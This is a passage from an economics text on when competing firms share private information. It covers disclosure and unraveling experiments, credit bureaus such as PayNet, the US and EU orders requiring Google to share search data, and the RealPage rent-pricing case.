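In the middle range, firms that don't yet know their own quality would agree to let a mediator read their quality records. Once they know it, the mediator can learn nothing by asking them. The classic comparison of average profits would predict sharing here, so it is a poor guide to what firms do when they already know their quality and nobody can check what they say.

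Dai and Merotto leave out mediators that can verify reports or have their own data, but many real mediators fit one or both descriptions. For example, software that reads prices and sales directly from a firm's accounts does not depend on the firm's honesty. The impossibility result applies better to a consultant who phones managers to ask what they expect next season.

### Information that a firm can prove

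A firm whose information is backed by audited accounts or signed orders can withhold it but cannot lie about it. Rivals may still learn something from its silence.

Suppose the two price-setting firms can prove their demand shocks, and each knows that the other knows its own. If neither ever disclosed anything, each would assume its rival had the average shock of 0. A firm with a shock above 0 would then gain by proving it, because the rival would raise its price. Once those firms disclose, the silent firms are those with shocks below 0, which average −0.25. Firms between −0.25 and 0 then gain by disclosing too, which lowers the average for silent firms to −0.375. This process, which economists call *unraveling*, continues until only the weakest firm has nothing to gain from disclosing.

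The result is full pooling, even though 42% of firms would have voted against it after seeing their shocks. Those firms disclose because silence would make them look even weaker. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives sufficient conditions for firms and other players to reveal everything in this way before they compete. *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez‐Richet, 2014) characterizes the games in which full disclosure can be an equilibrium.

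Unraveling also occurs when price-setting firms can prove their costs. Each firm wants its rival to think its costs are high, so the firms with the highest costs disclose first and the rest follow, provided that costs lie between known limits. No mediator could get this information by asking. Before price-setters learn their costs, they prefer to keep them private, as we saw earlier, so they would gain from a binding promise at that stage not to disclose them.

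Unraveling can stop early if a firm may be uninformed, because a firm with bad news can then pass for one with no news. *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) shows how this works in a laboratory experiment where firms choose quantities.

In each round, one student played the manager and another played the opponent. Each chose an output, and the price was 20 minus their combined output. The cost per unit was equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, and in half of the sessions it was the same for both players. The manager learned this cost with a probability that both players knew, and could either disclose it truthfully or send a question mark.

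A manager wants the opponent to believe that costs are high, because the opponent will then produce less. Suppose managers are informed 70% of the time and hide only a cost of 2. A question mark then comes from either an uninformed manager or one with a cost of 2, and the average cost in these cases is 3.125. The opponent responds by producing 5.6 units, compared with 6 if it knew the cost was 2, so managers with that cost do better to stay silent. Managers with a cost of 4 or 6 do better to disclose it, because the opponent then produces only 5.3 or 4.7 units. If managers are always informed, hiding a cost of 2 doesn't work, because only managers with that cost would stay silent and the opponent could infer it.

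Ackert and colleagues ran 12 sessions with eight students each, 96 in all. The students played 16 rounds, with pairs drawn afresh every time, and earned about $26 on average. In the sessions where both players had the same cost, managers who knew it disclosed it this often:

| Chance that the manager is informed | Cost of 2 | Cost of 4 | Cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 57% | 75% | 100% |
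| 100% | 28% | 35% | 53% |

The first two rows roughly fit the theory, although at 90% managers often disclosed a cost that they should have hidden. The last row contradicts the theory, which predicts that managers will always disclose when everyone knows they are informed. They disclosed less than half the time. Each row covers only eight managers, so the exact percentages mean little, but a shortfall this large is hard to attribute to chance.

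In the other sessions, the uncertain cost applied only to the manager. Theory predicts that these managers will disclose low costs to warn the opponent that they will produce a lot. Ackert and colleagues found no such pattern, and opponents did not change their output in response to the disclosures.

Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, ran a larger test with 210 students, mostly with backgrounds in business or economics. Demand was either low or high. In the treatments below, students played 50 rounds, both levels of demand were equally likely, and firms that could receive information did so 90% of the time. In theory, firms that set quantities should disclose only low demand, which discourages the rival from producing, while firms that set prices should disclose only high demand, which encourages the rival to charge more.

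| Market | Low demand disclosed | High demand disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, identical goods, one firm can disclose | 98% | 46% |
| Quantities, identical goods, both can disclose | 86% | 56% |
| Quantities, differentiated goods, one firm can disclose | 82% | 14% |
| Prices, differentiated goods, one firm can disclose | 39% | 95% |
| Prices, differentiated goods, both can disclose | 42% | 85% |

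The results go in the predicted direction in every row, and that direction reverses when firms set prices, also as predicted. But students disclosed more than the theory predicts, often giving away information that helped their rival. When asked at the end to commit to a rule in advance, many chose to disclose everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some students may not have seen the strategic value of withholding information, while others may have felt that doing so was a kind of lie.

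In a further treatment, demand was low 90% of the time and firms chose quantities. One firm learned the level of demand 30% of the time and its rival 90%. In theory, the less informed firm discloses only high demand. Its rival probably knows the level of demand already, so the rival mainly learns from the disclosure that this firm also knows and will produce a lot. Students in this role instead disclosed low demand 94% of the time and high demand 37%. Both experiments suggest that people understand what a disclosure reveals to a rival about the market, but overlook what it reveals about their own plans.

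Jansen and Pollak also cite laboratory evidence, including Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), that unraveling occurs if the people who receive the disclosures get enough feedback. The opponents in Ackert and colleagues' experiment played sixteen rounds against changing partners, which may have been too few to learn how to interpret silence. Unraveling therefore seems more likely between firms that have dealt with each other for years than between strangers.

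### Dealing with the same rivals again

Firms that compete every season have another reason to be honest, even when nobody can check a report at the time. Suppose the two price-setters with private demand agree to pool their shocks each season. Sales figures published afterwards show whether each report was true, and the firms stop sharing for good after any lie.

The most tempting lie is for a firm with slightly weak demand to claim the strongest possible demand. The firm gains 0.023 once but then loses the benefit of pooling, which averages 0.0087 a season. Every firm therefore does better by being honest in every season if it values next season's profit at 73% or more of this season's. Most firms discount a year's delay by much less than 27%, so the arrangement looks easy to sustain where lies come to light quickly and the same firms stay in the market. Price-fixing is also easiest to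 sustain under these conditions.

Firms may never learn for certain whether a rival lied or withheld information. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) considers firms that could share information about their computer security, though each would rather conceal its own. A monitor, which sometimes makes mistakes, publishes an assessment of who has shared. If the firms are patient enough, they can come close to full sharing by basing their decisions on these assessments alone, although a firm will occasionally be punished when it doesn't deserve it.

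Firms' beliefs about each other also matter. In *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019) had subjects pass information back and forth in a game with no fixed end. Sharing depended more on whether a player expected the other to want to reciprocate than on whether the other would be able to.

Rivals can harm their customers by sharing information honestly. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, notes that many cartels exchange self-reported sales figures to check that members keep to their agreed market shares. Spector finds that these reports can help a cartel even if nobody can verify them and the true figures come out later. The members can use the reports to shift market share among themselves so that none has a reason to misreport.

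A platform can also give rivals a continuing reason to contribute by offering members information they would otherwise lack. de Zegher and Lo (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Market Information from Competitors*, designed such a scheme with an information-sharing platform in Indonesia, for markets where many firms have little access to price information. A trader who reports a good price risks losing business to competitors who read the report. The platform therefore discloses only part of what it collects, chosen so that every participating firm gains. De Zegher told MIT Sloan (2020) that disclosing everything to everyone would change firms' competitive positions, whereas the algorithm releases as much as it can while keeping those positions balanced.

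De Zegher and Lo find that the scheme can work if the information it provides is valuable enough. A trader who needs prices every week would lose more by leaving than one who sells a single harvest, so regular traders should be the easiest to keep in the scheme. By June 2020, the researchers were testing it in a field experiment in Indonesia.

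## Lenders who decide whether to join a credit bureau

A bank that has lent to a firm for years knows whether the firm pays on time, but a rival bank knows mostly what the firm tells it, and a firm that has missed payments has good reason not to disclose them. *Credit bureaus* act as mediators by collecting lenders' records of who borrowed and who repaid, then selling lenders reports on new applicants. Many bureaus are voluntary, so their membership records show when real competitors agreed to pool what they knew.

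A lender profits from its private records because they make it hard for good borrowers to leave. A new lender can't tell which applicants their old lender has just turned down, so it has to charge everyone more to cover its losses on them, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. The old lender can then charge its good borrowers nearly as much, although it knows they are safe. If it joins a bureau, its rivals can identify those borrowers and offer them a better rate, but it can also look up its rivals' borrowers.

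### Newcomers and neighbouring lenders

Pagano and Jappelli (1993), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, model this trade-off with a set of towns, each with one lender. Fernández Ruiz (2015), in *Los modelos de intercambio de información crediticia*, sets out the details. Some borrowers are safe and others risky. The lender can tell which of its town's long-standing residents are safe, but it knows nothing about newcomers, who make up a share m of the people in town.

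A loan costs the lender R to fund, and borrowers' valuations of a loan are spread evenly between 0 and V. A borrower who repays with probability q, and owes D, expects to pay x = qD. The lender's profit per potential borrower is

(x − R)(1 − x/V),

which is highest at x = (V + R)/2.

The numbers are exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple. Let R be 100 and V be 200, so the lender would like an expected payment of 150. Half of all borrowers are safe and always repay. The other half repay only half the time and otherwise pay nothing. Lenders in neighbouring towns can also lend here, but at a cost of 120.

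Without sharing, the lender charges safe residents 150. A neighbour can't profitably undercut this, because any offer below 150 would also attract risky borrowers, who would repay less than 75 on average. The local lender charges risky residents 240, because a neighbour could offer them that rate and still cover its cost of 120 when they repay half on average. Any charge low enough to attract safe newcomers is below 200, so it loses money on risky ones. The lender therefore does best to charge all newcomers 240, and the safe ones don't borrow.

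If all the lenders share their records, a neighbour can offer safe borrowers 120, and the local lender has to match that.

| Profit per potential borrower | No sharing | All lenders share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe resident | 12.5 | 8 |
| Safe newcomer | 0 | 8 |
| Risky resident or newcomer | 8 | 8 |

Sharing therefore costs a lender 4.5 on each safe resident and earns it 8 on each safe newcomer, so the lender gains overall if newcomers make up more than 36% of the town. If the neighbours' cost were 130 instead of 120, they would be a weaker threat, and the threshold would fall to 16%. With no threat from neighbours, sharing would cost the lender only its share of the bureau's running costs.

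Now suppose there are five towns, each with 1,000 potential borrowers. Newcomers make up half the population in four busy towns and a tenth in a quiet one. They come from too far away for lenders in neighbouring towns to know them.

| | Each busy-town lender | Quiet-town lender | All five lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 7,125 | 9,625 | 38,125 |
| All five share | 8,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
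| Only the busy-town lenders share | 7,900 on average | 9,625 | 41,225 |

The quiet-town lender stays out, and a side payment won't bring it in. It would lose 1,625 by joining. The four busy-town lenders gain 3,500 between them when everyone shares, but they can get all but 400 of that by sharing without it, because few of their newcomers come from the quiet town. Staying out costs the quiet-town lender nothing. Its neighbours can now identify safe newcomers in its town and lend to them, but it never had those customers. Borrowers would gain about 5,200 if it joined, far more than the lenders would lose.

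Sharing also reduces the proportion of loans that go bad in a busy town from 38% to 25%, because safe newcomers start to borrow. In a version of the model where risky borrowers are less likely to default, the lender charges newcomers a rate at which both kinds borrow. Sharing then lowers the rate for safe newcomers and raises it for risky ones. Total lending falls, because more risky borrowers drop out than safe ones come in.

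Pagano and Jappelli's evidence came from comparing countries. In the working-paper version, Jappelli and Pagano (1991) reported that lenders shared widely in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where households moved often and consumer lending was large. Lenders shared very little in Belgium and Italy, where neither was true. This fits the model, but there are too few countries to separate the effect of mobility from that of other differences between them.

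### Why a lender might reveal some of its good borrowers

A lender can also use disclosure to keep a new competitor small. Bouckaert and Degryse (2006), in *Entry and Strategic Information Display in Credit Markets*, noted that lenders contribute records to many private registries even though they could see the records there without contributing. They argued that lenders do this because an incumbent can reveal some of its profitable borrowers to make the rest look bad.

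Suppose an incumbent has 70 good borrowers and 30 bad ones. An entrant would earn 10 on each good borrower and lose 20 on each bad one. If it can't tell them apart, it expects to earn 100 from the whole group, so it bids for everyone. If the incumbent reveals 30 of the good borrowers, the remaining group has 40 good and 30 bad, and the entrant would lose 200 by bidding for them. The entrant therefore competes only for the 30 revealed borrowers, and the incumbent keeps the other 40 good ones.

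Bouckaert and Degryse find that an incumbent lender can deter an entrant by revealing some of its good borrowers when the information gap is moderate. With 50 good and 50 bad borrowers, the entrant would stay away without any disclosure. With 95 good and 5 bad, the incumbent would have to reveal more than 85 of the good borrowers to deter it, leaving fewer than 10 to protect.

Lenders may also want to limit what they share so that borrowers have more reason to repay. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1994) shows that pooling only records of past defaults can bring larger efficiency gains than pooling everything. A default damages a borrower's reputation most when other lenders have little else to judge by. If they also see the previous lender's full assessment, a good borrower has less to fear from a default.

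The lenders described so far already have borrowers. Lenders that agree to share information before they have any compete less for their first borrowers, for the same reason as the shops that agreed to pool before they had customers. Fernández Ruiz describes a two-period model by Gehrig and Stenbacka in which sharing raises initial interest rates by more than the banks later save by avoiding bad projects, and good borrowers pay the difference.

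In a similar 2004 model by Bouckaert and Degryse, a bank gains by promising to reveal its clients' records even if its rival reveals nothing. The rival can later avoid that bank's bad clients, but the bank can't avoid the rival's. Winning a client at the start is therefore worth more to the bank that made the promise, so it bids harder and captures the whole market. Both banks want to make such a promise, so they end up sharing records without being required to. The result depends on most borrowers being good, because a bank won't bid for strangers if few of them are.

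### A credit market in the laboratory

*The emergence of information sharing in credit markets* (Brown and Zehnder, 2010) tested the trade-off between newcomers and competition in an experiment where participants played lenders and a computer played the borrowers. Each of two regions had two lenders, and each lender started out knowing which borrowers in its own sector were good. A loan to a good borrower produced three times the money invested, and a loan to a bad one produced nothing.

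Each lender first decided whether to join a bureau with reciprocal access. There was then a known probability that all the borrowers in the two regions would swap places. If they did, the lender's own information became useless, and it could learn about its new borrowers only from the bureau. If they stayed, the lender had an advantage over its neighbour, unless both had joined. Lenders could serve the neighbour's borrowers at an extra cost of 60 or 160, and borrowers took the cheapest offer.

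Fernández Ruiz gives the share of lenders who joined:

| | Weak competition (extra cost of 160) | Strong competition (extra cost of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers move 75% of the time | 90% | 86% |
| Borrowers move 25% of the time | 56% | 47% |

Both effects are in the direction Pagano and Jappelli predict. Greater borrower mobility raised membership by 34 to 39 percentage points, while stronger competition lowered it by only 4 to 9. In the working-paper version, Brown and Zehnder (2008) call the effect of competition second-order. These sizes depend on the costs and probabilities chosen for the experiment, so they don't show that real lenders care little about competition.

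### How lenders joined PayNet

PayNet, a US credit bureau for equipment finance, opened in 2001. Its members lend small firms money for equipment such as trucks, copiers and farm machinery. Before PayNet, lenders often signed contracts without knowing whether the borrower had kept up payments on similar contracts. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, followed 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the market.

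PayNet enforced reciprocal access strictly. Only members could buy reports, and to join, a lender had to agree to share all its past, present and future credit files. Members paid for each report and couldn't download files in bulk, which prevented lenders from joining, copying the database and leaving. PayNet took records straight from members' computer systems, audited them, compared them with public filings and other lenders' data, and expelled members that misreported. It also left lenders' names out of its reports.

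The first members had to share their records without knowing what they would get back, the same problem that made the producers' pool hard to start. Wells Fargo said at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined in the first two years.

The rule on past records also made the study possible, because it let Liberti and colleagues see how lenders had behaved before joining. They divided the industry into markets by type of equipment and region, such as trucks in the Northeast. In each market they measured the *switch rate*, the proportion of borrowers who left their lender in a given quarter. The typical rate was only 3%. They take a low rate as a sign that lenders' private knowledge keeps borrowers from leaving.

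If so, a lender has little to lose from sharing when borrowers in its home markets already switch lenders often. It has much to gain when borrowers rarely switch in the markets it might enter, because existing lenders' private knowledge keeps it out. Liberti and colleagues measured switching rates in both sets of markets before PayNet opened, so the bureau could not have influenced them, and controlled for events that affected all lenders in the same year.

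Lenders took an average of 5.2 years to join. They joined about 1.5 years earlier if the switch rate in their home markets was one standard deviation higher, and about 1.6 years later if the switch rate in potential new markets was one standard deviation higher. Lenders with large loan portfolios joined early, while those that held a large share of their home markets or specialised in a few types of equipment joined late. After joining, lenders entered 20% more new markets a year, and these had lower switch rates than the markets they had entered before.

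This is good evidence for the trade-off in the theory, though lenders did not join at random. A low switch rate could reflect long contracts or good service as well as private knowledge. Liberti and colleagues found similar results when they measured the information gap by market concentration or by how many borrowers had only one lender, but these measures have the same weakness.

### What happened to the lenders that waited

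The quiet-town lender in the five-town example lost nothing by staying out, but lenders that stayed out of PayNet were more likely to lose borrowers. Many firms borrowed from two lenders, one of which joined years before the other. Once the first lender had shared a firm's file, the firm's chance of leaving the outside lender in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, an increase of nearly 25% over the usual rate. The comparison is between borrowers of the same outside lender in the same quarter, so a general decline at that lender can't explain the increase.

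Nonmembers' market share also fell as membership grew in their home markets. The paper reports a loss of about an eighth each time membership doubled, but its coefficient is for the natural logarithm of membership, so the loss is about 9%. More of the nonmembers' remaining borrowers fell behind on payments, which suggests that the better ones were leaving. Lenders joined sooner when more of their local competitors were members, especially if they were already losing borrowers. Citibank compared the bureau to a network of cash machines, which every bank eventually has to join because its competitors have.

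Liberti and colleagues also compared borrowers' credit before and after their files entered the bureau, relative to other firms in the same industry and quarter.

| Borrower's record over the previous three years | Change in total credit |
|---|---|
| All borrowers | +3.2% |
| No payment more than 30 days late | +8.6% |
| A payment more than 30 days late | −9.7% |
| A payment more than 90 days late | −17.2% |

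The extra credit for good borrowers came from new lenders, while existing lenders lent less to borrowers with bad records. The share of borrowers behind on a payment fell by 2.4 percentage points, and all of the improvement was among those with bad records. They may have paid more promptly because other lenders could now see late payments. *The Economic Consequences of Borrower Information Sharing* (Sutherland, 2016) also found that a US commercial bureau made it easier for firms to change lenders, especially for young or small firms and those without defaults. New contracts became shorter.

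The PayNet data do not show whether lenders as a group gained, because the bureau doesn't collect interest rates and the study doesn't measure profits. Lenders may have joined because sharing was profitable, or, like the three producers who would have preferred no pool, because being left outside was worse. The losses of nonmembers fit both explanations. The study also has no records from lenders that never joined. These include two of the ten largest, whose refusal is the most important for the theory to explain. Liberti and colleagues do show fairly convincingly that the bureau didn't help lenders collude, since collusion should have made borrowers switch less, and they switched more.

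### Card lenders that stopped sharing

US consumer bureaus have no reciprocity rule, so a lender can buy other lenders' records without contributing its own. No law requires lenders to contribute, but most do, because borrowers have more reason to repay when they know a default will appear on their record, and because regulators encourage sharing. Many payday lenders and providers of "buy now, pay later" loans don't share.

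Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025), in *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied information that lenders stopped sharing about how much each credit cardholder paid each month. Between 2013 and 2022, the proportion of credit card accounts with this information fell by 53 percentage points. None of the six largest card lenders now shares it. Over the same years, sharing of actual payments increased for car loans, mortgages and unsecured loans.

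The change followed a product that the bureaus introduced in 2013, which combined balances with payments to tell apart customers who had looked alike to rival lenders. For example, two customers might each owe $2,000 on their monthly statement. One might be paying off the full amount every month and spending another $2,000, which earns the card company fees from shops. The other might be carrying an old debt and paying interest on it. Rivals could use the results to decide whom to send offers.

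Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad used a 10% sample of US credit reports to test whether this explains the withdrawal. Payment data improved predictions of a card's fee income from shops, after rewards, by 31%, but did little to predict profits on car loans or unsecured loans, whose lenders kept sharing. The card lenders that stopped sharing had more to protect, since average spending on their cards was 31% higher than at the lenders that continued. After the product launched, the customers whose payment data it exposed most opened relatively more new cards, so the threat to their lenders was real.

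The card lenders kept sharing balances and missed payments, which the rules require of any lender that shares at all. They withheld only the information that showed rivals which customers were worth taking. Each lender chose this selective sharing without any agreement with the others. They kept their access to others' records, whereas a PayNet member that held back part of its files would have risked expulsion. The case supports the prediction that lenders share less when the information helps rivals more. It doesn't show that a reciprocity rule would have kept the largest lenders in, since each already has payment records on a great many customers.

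Chicago Booth's *Why Your Credit Report Stopped Showing Your Card Payments* reports researchers' calculation that credit scores would be significantly more accurate with the withheld payment data. Without it, consumers pay more and can borrow less, on car loans and mortgages as well as cards.

### Registers and open banking

Some countries require banks to report their loans, usually those above a minimum size, to a *public credit register* run by a central bank or regulator. Other banks can then see a borrower's debts. Jappelli and Pagano, in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, compared countries and found more bank lending and fewer signs of default where lenders shared information, whether through private bureaus or public registers. Governments were more likely to set up registers where private sharing had not developed and the law protected lenders poorly. These differences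 make a simple comparison of countries with and without registers unreliable.

Brazil provides a cleaner test because it changed the loan size above which banks had to report to its register. Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira found in *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market* that risky firms borrowed more once their loans entered the register, mostly from new lenders, while safer firms got lower rates from their existing lenders. This supports the idea that keeping records private had protected existing lenders from competition. But risky firms defaulted more often on loans from their new lenders. At PayNet, by contrast, firms with bad records ended up with less credit. The two results need not conflict, since a risky firm may never have missed a payment.

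The United States has also required card lenders to share customers' credit limits since 2010. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad found that cardholders who looked less risky once their limits were shared took out more new cards from other lenders. They conclude that requiring lenders to share payment data would also increase competition. That seems likely, but card lenders might respond differently to sharing payment data, which reveals more about a customer's spending than a credit limit does. FinDev Gateway's *How Can Data Sharing Help Improve Access to Credit* (2024) warns that organisations may invest less in collecting data if they have to share it.

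*Open banking* rules let customers decide whether to share their account data. If a customer asks, their bank must pass the data to another company, such as a lender that wants to see their income and spending. FinDev Gateway points out that giving consumers this power doesn't necessarily improve lenders' information. Someone with a poor record has little reason to share it. Lenders may then assume that anyone who refuses is a bad risk, just as rivals drew conclusions when a firm that could have proved strong demand stayed silent. A person who only wants privacy would have to share their data or pay more to borrow.

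In theory, open banking can leave all borrowers worse off while lenders gain, for example if the data show a new lender which borrowers need money urgently and will accept a high rate. PayNet, Brazil's register and the US credit-limit rule don't test this, because none of them lets borrowers decide whether to share their data.

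## Information sharing that the law orders or forbids

Credit registers and open banking rules require lenders to share records they would rather keep private. Similarly, a US court and the European Commission have each ordered Google to give competitors data from its search engine. The law can also restrict exchanges that firms want, as in the case of RealPage, whose software recommended rents using data supplied by competing landlords.

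### Why Google would not share willingly

A search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they choose. An engine with few users collects little data on rare queries, and most queries are rare. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), an account of the Commission's reasoning, reports that between 80% and 90% of queries over 13 months were each entered by only one user. It puts Google's share of the world search market at about 90% and Microsoft Bing's at about 5%.

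The market-share model for firms with training data shows what a dominant engine stands to lose. In this example, the engine has 900 records and its rival has 50. Precision is again n/(n + 100), but users now react more strongly to differences in precision (r = 2), so the dominant engine gets 88% of users.

| | Dominant engine's profit | Rival's profit | Share of users who find what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
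| No sharing | 0.791 | 0.040 | 0.832 |
| Full pooling | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.905 |
| Dominant engine gives everything and receives nothing | 0.448 | 0.455 | 0.902 |

Full pooling would raise the dominant engine's precision only from 0.900 to 0.905, while its share of users would fall from 88% to 50%. The firm that runs it would therefore refuse, even though pooling would help seven more users in every hundred find what they want.

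In this model, the rival could buy the data. The rival would gain 0.415 and the dominant engine would lose 0.344, so both would benefit from any price between those figures. But the model leaves out advertising prices. Advertisers who could turn to a second good search engine might bargain for lower rates. The engines' joint profit could then fall, leaving no price that both would accept.

### What happened when Google designed the scheme

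The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival engines anonymised data on queries, results, rankings and clicks, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

According to PPC Land, only one company licensed the data in Google's first offer, and it acquired just a small sample. Google released the data once a quarter, and they were 4.5 months old on average. A query was included only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This rule and a similar one for results removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, including most of the rare ones that small engines lack. A full quarterly file cost up to €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue.

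The law required Google to share data, but Google still chose the privacy method, the price and the delay, and it had no commercial reason to make the data useful. Its privacy concerns may be sincere, but the strictest privacy method also protected its lead over competitors.

In July 2026 the Commission therefore specified the scheme itself. Under its method, a query can pass if each of its words or names appears in the queries of more than 50 signed-in users, even if few people have typed the whole query. This test removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

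### What the two orders require

The US order follows a 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive contracts. Judge Amit Mehta decided the remedies in September 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the exact terms that December. The EU terms below come from the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company).

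| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data on web pages | Addresses in Google's index, when Google first saw and last visited each page, and a spam score | Only the addresses of pages that Google showed to users |
| Data on searches | The user data behind two of Google's models, GLUE and RankEmbed, at least twice | Queries, results, their positions and what users did with them, in daily batches at least seven days old |
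| Who can receive them | Actual or potential competitors in search, search text advertising or generative AI, with a plan to invest and compete | Search engines and AI chatbots that search the web, with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU |
| Price | Marginal cost | The added cost of sharing, plus a capped return on the capital it requires |
| Duration | Six years from February 2026 | Up to five years for each recipient |

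Both orders include AI companies among the recipients because the authorities want to stop Google's lead in search from carrying over to AI products. Neither order requires Google to hand over its algorithms. Under the EU decision, recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models. Under the US judgment, they can use it only to serve people through a search engine, search text ads or an AI product, and they can't pass it on without permission.

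In the United States, the governments that sued Google set the privacy safeguards, in consultation with a committee of five technical experts. Google then has up to six months to put them into practice. The EU decision is more specific, requiring Google to remove account names, internet addresses and exact times, drop queries with rare terms, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. Recipients must keep the data separate from their own, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before they receive any data and every year afterwards.

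Google says this isn't enough. In April 2026 it told journalists that its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission replied that Google had picked out the worst cases and had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify users on a large scale. When the Commission's own experts tried to work out which queries in groups of 1,000 came from the same person, they succeeded as little as 10% of the time for queries on similar topics and did little better than chance for unrelated ones. The final rules are also stricter than the draft, which required groups of only 50. People with unusual searches still face some risk, and the scheme relies on contracts and audits to protect them.

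### Where the cases stand

Google has challenged both orders. It sued the Commission at the EU's General Court on September 29, 2026, and The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that it also asked for the order to be suspended. The decision requires sharing to start in January 2027.

In the US case, both sides have appealed. Google wants the court of appeals in Washington to overturn the monopoly finding. The enforcers want the court to uphold it but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court over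 how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the enforcers' proposals go beyond what the judge ordered.

### Does compulsion weaken the incentive to collect data?

Both orders rest on the argument that better data will help rivals improve and so give users better alternatives. Search companies that might use the data told the Commission it would be valuable, and rated information on how long users spend with results at 4.2 out of 5 for importance, although they stood to benefit from saying so. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute also expects sharing to lower the barriers that come from Google's scale. But a better rival gains little if people never try it, and the US judgment still lets Google pay to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The enforcers' appeal over these payments therefore matters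 for the data remedy too.

The main economic objection is that firms will collect less data if they must share it. Google told the Commission that the measures amount to expropriation and let rivals free-ride on its investment.

In the two-engine example, suppose the dominant engine has 800 records and is deciding whether to gather another 100. Without sharing, the new records would raise its profit by 0.012. If it must give all its data to the rival, they would raise its profit by only 0.006, because they would no longer improve its position relative to the rival. They would still raise the share of users who find what they want by 0.011. If gathering the records costs 0.008, the duty to share stops the engine from making an investment that is worth more than it costs.

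If the extra records come free with ordinary searches, however, the engine will keep them whether or not it has to share them. Companies that want Google's data made this argument to the Commission. It's convincing for queries and clicks, which Google has to process anyway, but less so for data that cost money to produce. The EU decision requires Google to share the same kinds of search data it uses to improve its own engine. If Google paid to develop a better way of measuring how users respond to results, rivals might get those measurements too.

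The European Commission answers that Google will "retain all incentives to innovate" because it keeps its algorithms and shares only part of its data, in altered form. This claim is too strong because Google loses some of the advantage that new data would have given it over rivals, even though it can still profit from a better algorithm.

Neither price normally covers Google's cost of collecting the data. The US price covers only the direct cost of supplying them. Under the EU rules, Google may charge more if it shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collection, but with about 90% of the market, it would find this hard to show. It may also charge more to very large recipients, but never to small and medium-sized ones.

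The objection is weaker against the US order, which is a remedy for breaking the law. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that such a remedy should deny a company "the fruits of its statutory violation". A firm that must share its data only if it breaks the law can still expect to keep lawfully collected data to itself. The EU duty applies to gatekeepers even if they have done nothing wrong, so a growing company might take the duty into account long before it becomes a gatekeeper.

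Compulsory sharing could also make the recipients lazy. Both orders include safeguards against this. The US judgment lets competitors show Google's search results to their users, but for at most 40% of their queries in the first year and a declining share after that. They must also prove every year that they still plan to compete. The enforcers called this annual check red tape, but the judge sided with Google, which had warned that some recipients might just rebrand its results. The EU decision's safeguards are the seven-day delay, the five-year limit and a ban on systematically copying Google's results.

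### Landlords who wanted to share

Landlords chose to share data with RealPage. According to the complaint that the US Justice Department and eight states filed in August 2024, they gave the company non-public information about their apartments, including the rents and other terms of signed leases. RealPage's software combined this information with data from competing landlords and sent each landlord recommended rents.

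Each landlord had a good reason to join, even without intending to fix rents. Landlords set prices, and all of them are unsure how strong local demand will be. Price-setters in this position gain from sharing what they know, at their customers' expense.

The enforcers argued that RealPage went further and helped landlords avoid competing on rent. An invented example shows what they could gain. Two similar apartment buildings have no running costs, and each rents out

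120 − 0.05 × its own rent + 0.02 × the other building's rent

apartments.

| | Monthly rent | Apartments rented per building | Monthly income per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1,500 | 75 | $112,500 |
| Both charge the rent that is best for the pair | $2,000 | 60 | $120,000 |
| One undercuts the other | $1,600 | 80 | $128,000 |

The last row shows the landlord who undercuts. The other still charges $2,000 and earns $104,000.

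If both landlords follow a recommendation of $2,000, each earns $7,500 more a month than under competition. Tenants pay $500 more, and 30 fewer apartments are occupied. The shops that shared customers' locations also gained at their customers' expense, but each still set the prices that were best for itself. Each landlord, however, would do better by undercutting the other, so something has to discourage that. The complaint cited software features that made recommendations easy to accept and limited rent cuts.

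RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. Pricing software can also help landlords respond to the market. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that rents in buildings using it rose more than elsewhere in good times and fell more in bad times. But their model of the market fitted the data better when it assumed that landlords using the same software were coordinating. They estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to rent. The estimate depends on the model being right, since nobody can observe what rents in the same buildings would have been under competition.

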